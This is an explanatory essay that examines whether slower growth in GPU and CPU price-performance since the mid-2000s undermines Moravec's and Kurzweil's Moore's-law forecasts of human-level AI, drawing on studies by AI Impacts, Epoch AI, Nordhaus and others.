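# Slowing growth in computing power per dollar as an objection to Moore's-law AI forecasts

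## How did falling computer prices become a forecast of human-level AI?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, used the price of computing to forecast when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive. Computing had been getting cheaper for about a century, and both men extended the trend to the year when an inexpensive machine would perform as many operations per second as a human brain. The objection to their forecasts is that the trend has since slowed. In 2017 the research group AI Impacts reported that the price of computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years in the preceding quarter century.

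### The measures

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is an elementary step a processor takes, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or fetching one from memory. Later work mostly uses FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, which counts only arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two. Neither measures how fast a machine moves information between its parts, which may matter a good deal for anything that works like a brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates this separately for the brain in traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer follows links through a network of data.

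Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, usually adjusted for inflation. Its growth can be stated as a doubling time or as a tenfold time, the years it takes to multiply by ten. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so a doubling time of 12 months gives a tenfold time of 3.3 years, 18 months gives five years, and 24 months gives 6.6 years.

Strictly, Moore's law is about the density of transistors on a chip, not the price of computing. According to Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in the mid-1960s that engineers were doubling this density every 12 months, and a decade later he revised the figure to about 24. But in a 1995 talk, *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), Kurzweil had described the law in terms of price, saying that every 18 months the same money buys a computer with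 twice the speed and twice the memory. Many people use the term in this second sense.

Shrinking transistors connects the two versions. Electrons have less distance to travel in a smaller transistor, so it switches faster. If the number of transistors and their speed both double every two years, computing power quadruples in that time, which means it doubles every year. In *The Singularity*, an undated interview, Kurzweil gives this explanation for the yearly doubling. If transistors keep multiplying but stop getting faster, or if each new generation of chips costs more to make, Moore's law proper can hold while price-performance improves more slowly.

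### Three inputs and a premise

The forecast needs three numbers: the operations per second that match a brain, the price at which a machine counts as affordable, and the rate at which computing gets cheaper. They fix the date of brain parity, when hardware at the chosen price performs as many operations per second as the brain:

year of parity = starting year + tenfold time × log₁₀(R)

Here R is the brain's speed divided by the speed that the affordable sum buys in the starting year. If the forecaster has underestimated the brain's speed by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves later by the time computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold, which is only 3.3 years if it doubles every year. Kurzweil (2001) could therefore write in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that errors of several orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would move the prediction by only a few years. These delays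 are short only because the assumed growth is fast. If growth is slower, the date moves later and errors in the brain estimate also shift it by more.

Hardware that matches a brain would still need software to have human abilities, so both men added the premise that this software would arrive with the machines or soon after them.

### Moravec's derivation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina sends its output through about a million nerve fibres. Each reports on edges or motion in one small patch of the image, and the whole set refreshes about ten times a second. A vision program needed roughly 100 instructions to make one such detection. So:

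- one million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions for each image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
- the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The last step assumes that a cubic centimetre of cortex does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec conceded that his total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, and it would be far too low for a program that copied the brain cell by cell.

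Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, though at anything else it matched only about a thousand. The chess figure is one thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different total.

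Moravec chose his price threshold on economic grounds. In 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few million MIPS, so he expected their successors to surpass the brain's computing power within about a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to spend a $20 million machine on one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make sense only when they cost less than people, at about $1,000 each. Lowering the price from $20 million to $1,000 would require computing power per dollar to grow by a factor of 20,000, or about 14 more doublings.

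To estimate the rate of growth, Moravec plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, he wrote, machines suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

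By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so computing power per dollar had to grow 100-million-fold from there to reach his target. Ignoring inflation, it would get there by about 2017 if it doubled every year, and by 2030 if it doubled every 18 months. "Before 2030" was therefore a fairly cautious reading of the curve as it stood in 1998. It required growth close to the 1980s rate to continue for four decades, though not the fastest rate on the chart.

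Moravec knew that engineers doubted this. He answered by pointing to the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components, their finest details were nearing three micrometres, and experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and heat, stray radiation and random variation in impurities all looked like barriers. The industry then found shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. According to Moravec, the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, unnoticed by engineers busy perfecting the established process, and funding to put them into production came once the need was acute. He interpreted similar warnings in 1996 the same way. He saw billion-dollar factories as a sign of fierce competition, and he expected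 switches based on quantum interference to take over as ordinary transistors reached their limits.

This argument rests on one earlier false alarm. It is a good reply to anyone who says that a list of engineering problems proves progress is about to end. It gives much less reason to expect a particular rate of progress, because an industry can solve every problem on the list and still find each solution more expensive than the last.

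Moravec (1998) gave evidence for the premise about software in *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter of his book *Robot*. He argued that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and his strongest example was computer vision. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow a complex patch of grey, with 100 it could follow a road, and with 10,000 it could pick out objects in clutter. His data ended there, at one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power.

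Moravec also had to explain why AI had disappointed for so long while computers improved so much. He argued that AI researchers had not benefited, because their budgets fell as fast as price-performance rose. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, the typical machine in an AI laboratory went from a $10 million supercomputer to a personal computer costing a few thousand dollars, so researchers worked with about 1 MIPS for thirty years. Once budgets could fall no further, the computing power available to them began to double yearly, and programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars soon followed. If that history is right, the computing power behind AI depends on spending as much as on price, yet his forecast holds spending fixed at $1,000 a machine.

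### How Moravec's earlier forecasts had moved

The 1998 date was his fourth. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out the sequence himself.

| Period | Operations per second for the brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10¹² | About a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
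| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The early dates failed because nobody paid for the project, so Moravec gave up on large budgets and waited for cheap machines instead. The last two rows show that between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and cut the price tenfold. Together these changes made the target a hundred times harder, but the date hardly moved because new data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster than before. The date could therefore prove too early if the faster decline turned out to be temporary.

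### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons, whereas Moravec had scaled up from one brain function. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this estimate conservatively high. It is 200 times Moravec's figure, a gap that would take between seven and eight years to close if computing power doubled every year. Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), and by 2024 he had lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

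Kurzweil usually gave "around 2020" as the date for a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain, but his calculations often came out later. The mathematical model in his 2001 essay gives 2023, while the essay's text says personal computers will get there by around 2020. His books of 1999 and 2005 projected 2025 for an ordinary personal computer, and he brought that forward to 2020 by counting on cheaper circuits built for the repetitive calculations of neural networks. The 2001 model makes the same allowance by counting only neural-network calculations from 2000 on. Kurzweil took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, a saving he valued at about six years. His forecast therefore included gains from specialised hardware from the beginning.

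Kurzweil's larger difference from Moravec concerned the growth rate of computing power per dollar. Moravec observed that the rate had been rising, and Kurzweil proposed a law to explain why. He plotted 49 well-known machines and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers. He also assumed that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power per dollar multiplied by total spending on computing, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Under these assumptions, computing power per dollar grows exponentially if spending is constant, and the growth rate itself keeps rising if spending also grows exponentially. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the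 latest, but he thought the trend would continue because new kinds of hardware would take over whenever an old one stalled.

The formula Kurzweil fitted to the data implies that computing power per dollar took about 13.6 years to grow tenfold at its 1900 pace, 4.0 years at its 2000 pace and 3.1 years at its 2020 pace. A trend that continued at its 2000 pace would therefore have fallen behind his curve. Even on that curve, $1,000 buys only about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2020, a seventeenth of his estimate for the brain. Because he chose the formula's constants to fit the twentieth-century machines, its good match with them is not separate evidence for the mechanism.

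Kurzweil was more explicit than Moravec that hardware would not be enough, calling it "necessary but not sufficient". In the 2008 article, he predicted that the software would arrive in 2029, nine years after the hardware. He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*: the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and working models of brain regions were being built soon after the data became available. AI Impacts replied that this argument makes software progress sound fast without measuring it in years or comparing it with hardware progress, so it cannot show that the software and hardware will arrive together.

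Kurzweil still relies on the price trend. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months, or increasing tenfold every 4.4 years. That is slower than the yearly doubling in his 2001 essay but more than twice as fast as the rate AI Impacts reported in 2017.

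## Did computing power per dollar start growing more slowly?

The claim of a slowdown goes back to AI Impacts' web page *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which examined whether computing had kept to its long-run price trend over the previous few years. A recent trend is harder to establish than a long-run one, as Katja Grace explained in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* (2017). A chart that climbs ten or fifteen orders of magnitude still shows the right slope if each point is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but errors that large would hide a threefold improvement over five or ten years.

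### What AI Impacts measured

AI Impacts looked at several kinds of hardware and kept only GPUs, graphics processing units, which do many calculations in parallel. It chose them on price because the forecasts depend on the cheapest way to buy a given amount of computing. The best GPUs sold for about $0.03 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS). Popular CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, cost at least about $0.71 per GFLOPS, Google's machine-learning chips about $0.95, and top supercomputers about $3. Renting computing power over the internet had cost about a hundred times more than other ways of getting it in 2015, and the rental price had only halved since.

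One of the two remaining sets of GPU data came from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. AI Impacts divided each chip's peak performance (calculated from its specifications) by what appeared to be its recommended price at launch, using performance in single precision (FP32), which stores each number in 32 bits. Performance per dollar for the best chips seemed to have improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, or tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Both ends of this range were estimated by eye from one chart, so the range is not a statistical margin of error.

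The other set came from Passmark, a company that publishes scores on its own speed test. AI Impacts collected archived copies of Passmark's page of best-value GPUs, using the prices at the time of each copy, so an old model that had become cheap counted at its reduced price. It tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 chips. It ignored the highest scores because they appeared in one copy and disappeared from the next, whereas chips that reflected real technical progress would have stayed on sale. Performance per dollar at the 95th percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years. The two sets agree, which is the best evidence on AI Impacts' page because one uses specifications and launch prices and the other uses test results and later prices.

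AI Impacts warned about the quality of its data. Sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining how they were measured, and on two occasions the same benchmark gave quite different results at different times. The researchers had to leave out many machines for lack of a launch price. They looked for mistakes when a calculation gave an unbelievable answer, so they expected the remaining errors to favour results they found believable. If they already believed in the four-year trend, that bias would have tended to hide a slowdown.

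AI Impacts also discarded its result for double precision, which uses 64 bits for each number. Performance per dollar there had not improved in five years and had become markedly worse. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing double-precision performance, which few GPU buyers needed, to make room for single precision. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that the trend in any one kind of arithmetic partly reflects what manufacturers choose to put on the chip.

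### Slower than what?

Neither set of GPU data shows growth slowing over the period it covers. AI Impacts saw "no particular sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017", and the slowdown appears only when its GPU growth rate is compared with those from older studies, which looked at other machines and used other measures. AI Impacts acknowledged that these differences in method might explain some of the gap. Grace thought they probably did not, but called the slowdown tentative.

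The GPU data therefore cannot date the change. AI Impacts' companion page, *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, later updated), places the slower rate in "the past 6-8 years". In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, quoted by the research group Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra put the doubling time of computing power per dollar at three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Usable GPU records begin close to 2008, since chips from before 2006 were built for graphics and their data sheets seldom give a FLOPS figure.

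The size of the slowdown depends just as much on which older study is used for comparison. William Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001) estimated that computer power grew by 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) extended a similar series to 2014, and both series draw heavily on Moravec's data. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulating a brain on a computer used a separate collection of CPU prices and calculated the trend in both MIPS and FLOPS.

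| Baseline | Measure | Tenfold time | How many times longer 12 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, most recent quarter century | MIPS or FLOPS | 4 years | 3.0 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 years | 2.3 |
| Nordhaus, 1940–2001 | Standard operations, roughly MIPS | 5.3 years | 2.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, since the 1940s | MIPS | 5.6 years | 2.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, since the 1940s | FLOPS | 7.7 years | 1.6 |

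The GPU figures are in FLOPS, so the last row is the closest match in units, and it shows the smallest slowdown. The comparison is still imperfect because Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOPS come from a program run on CPUs, and their margin of error runs from 6.5 to 9.2 years.

The four-year baseline is also weaker than it looks for the years just before the supposed change. Of the four long series that AI Impacts compared, only two had data after 2002. One was a Wikipedia table of cheap machines, which AI Impacts called dubious after failing to substantiate its 2015 entry. The other was Muehlhauser and Rieber's, which appears to cover only CPUs. In that series, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014, although AI Impacts noticed a sharp drop in the last few years. About half that period overlaps with the GPU record, and for those years the two rates describe different hardware,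 so the gap between them cannot all be a change in the pace of progress.

Nor was the earlier pace steady. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated a separate rate for each decade. Converted to tenfold times, his figures are:

- 1945–1955: 5.1 years
- 1955–1965: 5.4 years
- 1965–1975: 6.3 years
- 1975–1985: 10.7 years
- 1985–1995: 3.1 years
- from 1995: 3.8 years

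By this account, computing power per dollar had already gone through a decade of growth about as slow as the one AI Impacts described, and the fastest growth on record came right after it. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown or date it precisely, and the drop in 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Sandberg and Bostrom, using other data, also found that MIPS per dollar grew more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up. The four-year baseline comes from the unusually fast period after 1985. Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil can fairly measure the 2010s against that baseline, because both forecasters extrapolated from the same period, but it is a poor guide to how fast computing power per dollar normally grows.

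### Cheaper than the old trend predicted

Grace also found it puzzling that many of the 2017 prices were much lower than the old trends predicted, though some were higher. If progress had been slow for a decade, prices should have ended up above those trends.

Extending Moravec's chart to 2015 gives a price of about $1 per GFLOPS. Grace (2015) put the actual price at about $3 and considered that consistent with the chart. GPUs cost $0.03 per GFLOPS in 2017, a hundred times less than Grace's estimate. No hardware improved a hundredfold in two years, so the two figures must describe different things.

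Grace suggested several explanations: bad conversions between measures, disagreements among the old records, undetected errors, or an unrecorded burst of faster growth. The last is plausible if buyers moved from CPUs to GPUs. By AI Impacts' figures, a GPU delivered more than twenty times as many FLOPS per dollar as a cheap CPU, so anyone whose program could run on a GPU gained several years of progress at once by switching. A series that contains only GPUs omits that jump. The price of computing could therefore have fallen slowly since then and still be on or ahead of the old trend, at least for work that a GPU can do.

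### All GPUs or only the cheapest?

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with far more data. It merged two existing collections into a set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted a line to their single-precision FLOPS per dollar. The doubling time was 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. At that rate, FLOPS per dollar grows tenfold in 8.2 years, well below the 10 to 16 years of AI Impacts and close to Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years for FLOPS since the 1940s.

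Much of the disagreement with AI Impacts comes from which chips each group counted. A trend fitted to every GPU describes the typical product and includes expensive models that nobody would buy for value. When Epoch AI kept only the 57 chips with the highest FLOPS per dollar in each month, it found slower improvement. The doubling time rose to 2.95 years, and the time for a tenfold improvement rose to 9.8 years, with an interval of 8.5 to 11.7. Over 15 years at these rates, FLOPS per dollar grows about 68-fold for the typical GPU and 34-fold for the best, which halves the ratio between them.

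Moravec and Kurzweil asked what $1,000 could buy, so the best-value chips are the relevant ones. For those chips, Epoch AI's result reaches the lower end of the 2017 range. But a trend in record holders depends on few chips, and one wrong price can create a false record. Epoch AI preferred the figure for all chips, about 2.5 years, to describe GPU progress in general.

The estimate also depends on which prices are used. A follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), found that GPU computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 12.5 years at launch prices, but every 17 years at sellers' actual asking prices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), with data through 2025, found faster growth in raw speed, partly because it counted circuits that do only the matrix arithmetic used in AI.

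### Heat and clock speed

Engineers usually attribute the slowdown to heat. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed.

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by the same factor. If they also divide the voltage by k and multiply the clock speed by k, each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. The same area fits k² times as many transistors, so it produces the same amount of heat. This relationship is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, and for decades it allowed the industry to make chips faster without making them hotter.

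Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. At a fixed voltage, making transistors k times smaller and k times faster produces k² times as much heat in a given area. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially, but clock speeds fell well short of Kurzweil's 2005 projection, which he based on an industry forecast.

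Without rising clock speeds, the yearly doubling that Kurzweil described slows to one doubling every two years, so computing power per dollar takes 6.6 years to grow tenfold instead of 3.3. The end of Dennard scaling is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth after the mid-2000s, but it can't explain a tenfold time of 10 or 16 years without another factor, such as more expensive chips or slower growth in transistor counts. Muehlhauser and Rieber thought in 2014 that computations per dollar were still on their exponential path, but they warned of one such factor, "dark silicon", in which a chip may hold more transistors than it can power at once without overheating.

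### 2005 or 2015?

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), the Cambridge researchers Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton dated the slowdown later, finding that computing costs had fallen more slowly only since the mid-2010s. They concluded that slower progress in computing therefore could not explain weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s.

For CPUs they matched prices to scores on the SPEC benchmarks, a set of tests built from real applications. Two of their four measures record how fast a machine finishes a single task, and two record how many tasks it completes in a given time. For GPUs they used Epoch AI's data. They then fitted lines that could change slope in 2005 and 2015. They report decline rates in base-10 logarithms, which convert directly into tenfold times:

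| Period | CPUs, average of four measures | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 5.1 years | No data |
| 2005–2015 | 11 years | 7 years, from 2006 |
| 2015–2022 | 71 years | 12 years |

The CPU column does not support the date in their conclusion. The time needed for a tenfold improvement more than doubled after 2005, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four measures. Growth in their combined indexes of CPUs and GPUs also slowed by about half after 2005. The later date fits raw performance better than performance per dollar. The number of tasks a machine could complete kept rising at about the old rate until around 2015, while growth in its speed on single tasks had slowed ten years earlier, as expected from the end of Dennard scaling. The 71-year figure is extreme, in large part because of one measure on which costs rose. Without that measure, the average is about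 26 years.

Coyle and Hampton's method can show that growth was slower after 2015 than before, but it provides little evidence about when the slowdown began. They chose 2005 because of Dennard scaling and 2015 to make the periods roughly equal in length. A gradual decline, or a break in 2012 or 2017, could have produced much the same result.

Their CPU results also show how much estimated growth depends on the measure. By their average rates, CPU performance per dollar rose about 60-fold between 2000 and 2014, compared with about 3,000-fold in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data. One measure is based on instruction counts and the other on the running times of real programs, mostly on servers. The difference between the two results is larger than any slowdown under dispute.

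The GPU column is more useful because the growth rate changes within a single set of chips, measured the same way throughout. It provides the direct evidence of slowing that AI Impacts lacked in 2017, when its data reached only two years past the break. The estimate after 2015 is imprecise, with an interval of about 9 to 20 years. The earlier pace may also have been inflated by a one-time change. In an online discussion of *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance*, one of the collections Epoch AI used, a participant attributed especially fast gains between 2007 and 2012 to manufacturers adapting game graphics chips for general computing. Prices may also have contributed to the slowdown after 2015. AI Impacts blamed cryptocurrency miners for a rise in GPU prices in 2017, and Coyle and Hampton mention the shortages that began in 2020.

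Defenders of Kurzweil's curve reply that all these windows are too short. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) adopts Kurzweil's view that new types of hardware take over when old ones stall, so a decade of data covers only one type. It argues that the curve since 1900 remains intact, citing the AMD RX 7600, a $270 graphics card whose 21.5 trillion FLOPS put it close to the curve. The difficulty Grace described applies here, because a slow decade is barely visible on a chart that covers more than a century. The card also fits the slower trend. It cost about $0.0125 per GFLOPS, compared with $0.03 for the best GPU of 2017, a 2.4-fold improvement in six years. At that rate a tenfold gain takes about 16 years, or about 13 after adjusting for inflation.

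## Do chips built for AI restore the earlier pace?

Much of the evidence for a slowdown comes from FP32 arithmetic, which is more precise than neural networks usually need. Since 2016, chip designers have devoted a growing share of each chip to faster, lower-precision arithmetic and to the matrix multiplication that dominates AI work. Defenders of the older forecasts can therefore reply that a general FLOPS figure misses the progress that matters for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) notes that its chart uses FP32 and that AI training typically runs at lower precision, so real performance may be higher. In a later comment on Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), a co-author wrote that "FP32 is just not the right thing to look at" in modern machine learning, and that effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

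### Specialised hardware in the original forecasts

Moravec anticipated part of this reply in 1998, when he wrote that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task. Deep Blue was an extreme case, about 3,000 times as powerful at chess as at anything else. But he added that research tasks usually change, which means replacing a specialised machine but only reprogramming a universal one. AI chips largely avoid this problem because they specialise in a kind of arithmetic that networks use whether they translate text, recognise images or write software.

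But a tenfold saving from specialisation happens only once. It brings a forecast forward by the time computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold, and progress then continues at the pace it had before the saving. Restoring the earlier, faster pace would take a series of such savings, which is roughly what Kurzweil predicted. He counted five kinds of computing hardware in the twentieth century: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, a new kind will take over when progress in GPUs stalls.

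AI chips are integrated circuits with the same kind of transistors as other chips, so they are a new design within Kurzweil's fifth kind of hardware, not a sixth kind. He counted better design as part of the trend, but his forecast already allowed for cheaper neural-network hardware. Gains from AI chips therefore help to meet the forecast and can't be added to it.

### What the updated curve counts

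The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's chart. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), the lead had passed from CPUs to GPUs and then to ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, designed for one kind of work), and the leading chip was Tesla's Dojo, an ASIC for training neural networks. The newest points in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) are also GPUs and ASICs. Jurvetson placed Nvidia's Hopper chips between the two types and cited their 8-bit performance. The point at the top right is a prediction for 2026 of what a chip from the company Mythic might do if it moved from its old manufacturing process to a more modern one.

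The recent end of the curve therefore includes operations on 8-bit numbers, while many of the older machines worked with much longer ones. Counting 8-bit operations is reasonable for someone who wants to run neural networks, but it means the curve stays smooth partly because the definition of a calculation has changed.

The choice of circuit matters as much as the number format. A table in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* mixes FP16, FP8 and 8-bit integers, and lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, at 82.6 trillion operations per second. A commenter replied that this was the speed of the card's general circuits, and that its matrix circuits could perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The card therefore delivers either 52 billion or 413 billion operations per second per dollar, depending on which circuits are counted. If computing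 power per dollar doubled every year, that eightfold difference would equal three years of progress.

### Fewer bits and matrix circuits

Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so a chip of a given size can do more operations per second. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding because their outputs depend on sums of many small terms, so no single term has to be exact.

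Tensor cores save work in a different way. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock cycle, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Nvidia's first tensor core multiplied two 4×4 grids of FP16 numbers and added a third grid. The product has 16 entries, each the sum of four multiplications, so the tensor core did 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) says in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that such designs succeeded because they do more arithmetic per memory access and require less work to control. In the 4×4 example, the circuit uses each number from the first two grids four times, and one instruction covers the whole calculation.

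Nvidia added FP16 circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes together raised FP16 speed about tenfold. In 2020 Nvidia extended tensor cores to 32-bit inputs and added a shortcut for sparse data, which doubles the peak speed if at least two of every four values are zero. Its 2024 chips added 4-bit formats.

### AI Impacts' 2019 study

AI Impacts tested the effect of these changes in its 2019 follow-up. It combined peak speeds from chip specifications with 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs, which Passmark had recorded from online shops between 2011 and early 2020. It dropped the cheapest 5 percent of offers in each short period, to exclude bargains available only in tiny numbers, and fitted a trend to the best remaining offers. It also calculated trends from launch prices.

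| Type of arithmetic | Tenfold time, launch prices | Tenfold time, sellers' prices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 years | 17 years (16.3–18.1) |
| FP16 | 8 years | 10 years (8.8–11) |
| FP16 multiply-adds, including tensor cores | 4 years | 4.5 years (4–5.2) |

AI Impacts rounded the last figure to five years in its summary. On this measure the earlier pace had almost returned, while FP32 was improving more slowly than ever.

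However, the FP16 trends cover only about five years, the same years in which the new circuits arrived. AI Impacts warned that FP16 might be "catching up" because manufacturers were giving it more of the chip, without deeper technical progress. Some GPUs with tensor cores were roughly three times better than existing ones. At the fitted rate, operations per dollar rose about 13-fold in five years. Without the threefold jump, the increase would be about fourfold, a rate of tenfold in around eight years. This rough calculation suggests that much of the apparent recovery came from tensor cores.

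The narrow intervals are not much reassurance, since they measure how well a line fits these prices, not whether the prices are representative. AI Impacts effectively had one source of prices and no data on bulk purchases. It also reported that FP16 prices fell 14 percent a year in 2015 and 2016 and that a tenfold fall takes eight years, which is contradictory because a tenfold fall at that rate takes about 15 years.

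### Measurements through 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues cover a much longer period, with data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, which covers 24 chips, instead weights chips by sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them.

| Measure | Growth per dollar | Tenfold time |
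|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace, for comparison | 78% a year | 4 years |
| Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 5.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 40.8% a year | 6.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 31.3% a year | 8.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size | 9.0% a year | 27 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth | 7.8% a year | 31 years |

Epoch AI adjusted its prices for inflation, but Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. Adjusting theirs would shorten their FP16 and FP32 times by about half a year. These rates are clearly faster than the tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts reported in 2017. None is as fast as tenfold in four years, although the upper end of Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, 36 to 66 percent a year, corresponds to tenfold in 4.5 years.

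The FP16 result from Del Sozzo and colleagues also includes the tensor-core jump. Early GPUs had no FP16 circuits, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for those years. The series therefore switches partway through from 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. At 40.8 percent a year, operations per dollar grow about 470-fold in 18 years. If the new circuits supplied a factor of ten, the remaining 47-fold growth amounts to a tenfold increase about every 11 years. That time would be somewhat shorter if the new circuits also made the chips more expensive. The FP32 series has a similar problem from 2020 on, because it counts a tensor-core format that rounds 32-bit inputs to about FP16 precision before multiplying them.

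Epoch AI's measure is less sensitive to number formats because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long gets the same score in both formats. The correction works less well for Nvidia's B300. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, that chip is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its score depends on the format chosen.

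The larger weakness of the 49 percent figure is that it covers only three years and one change of chip generation, which is too little to give a dependable long-run rate. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose two main chips accounted for about 79 percent of the spending Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025.

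According to Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a rate of tenfold every 5.7 years. The A100, released in 2020 with tensor cores, was already nine or ten times as cost-effective as the P100, so the earlier pace did return for those four years. Progress then slowed to about a fourfold gain in the five years from the A100 to the GB300, or tenfold every eight or nine years.

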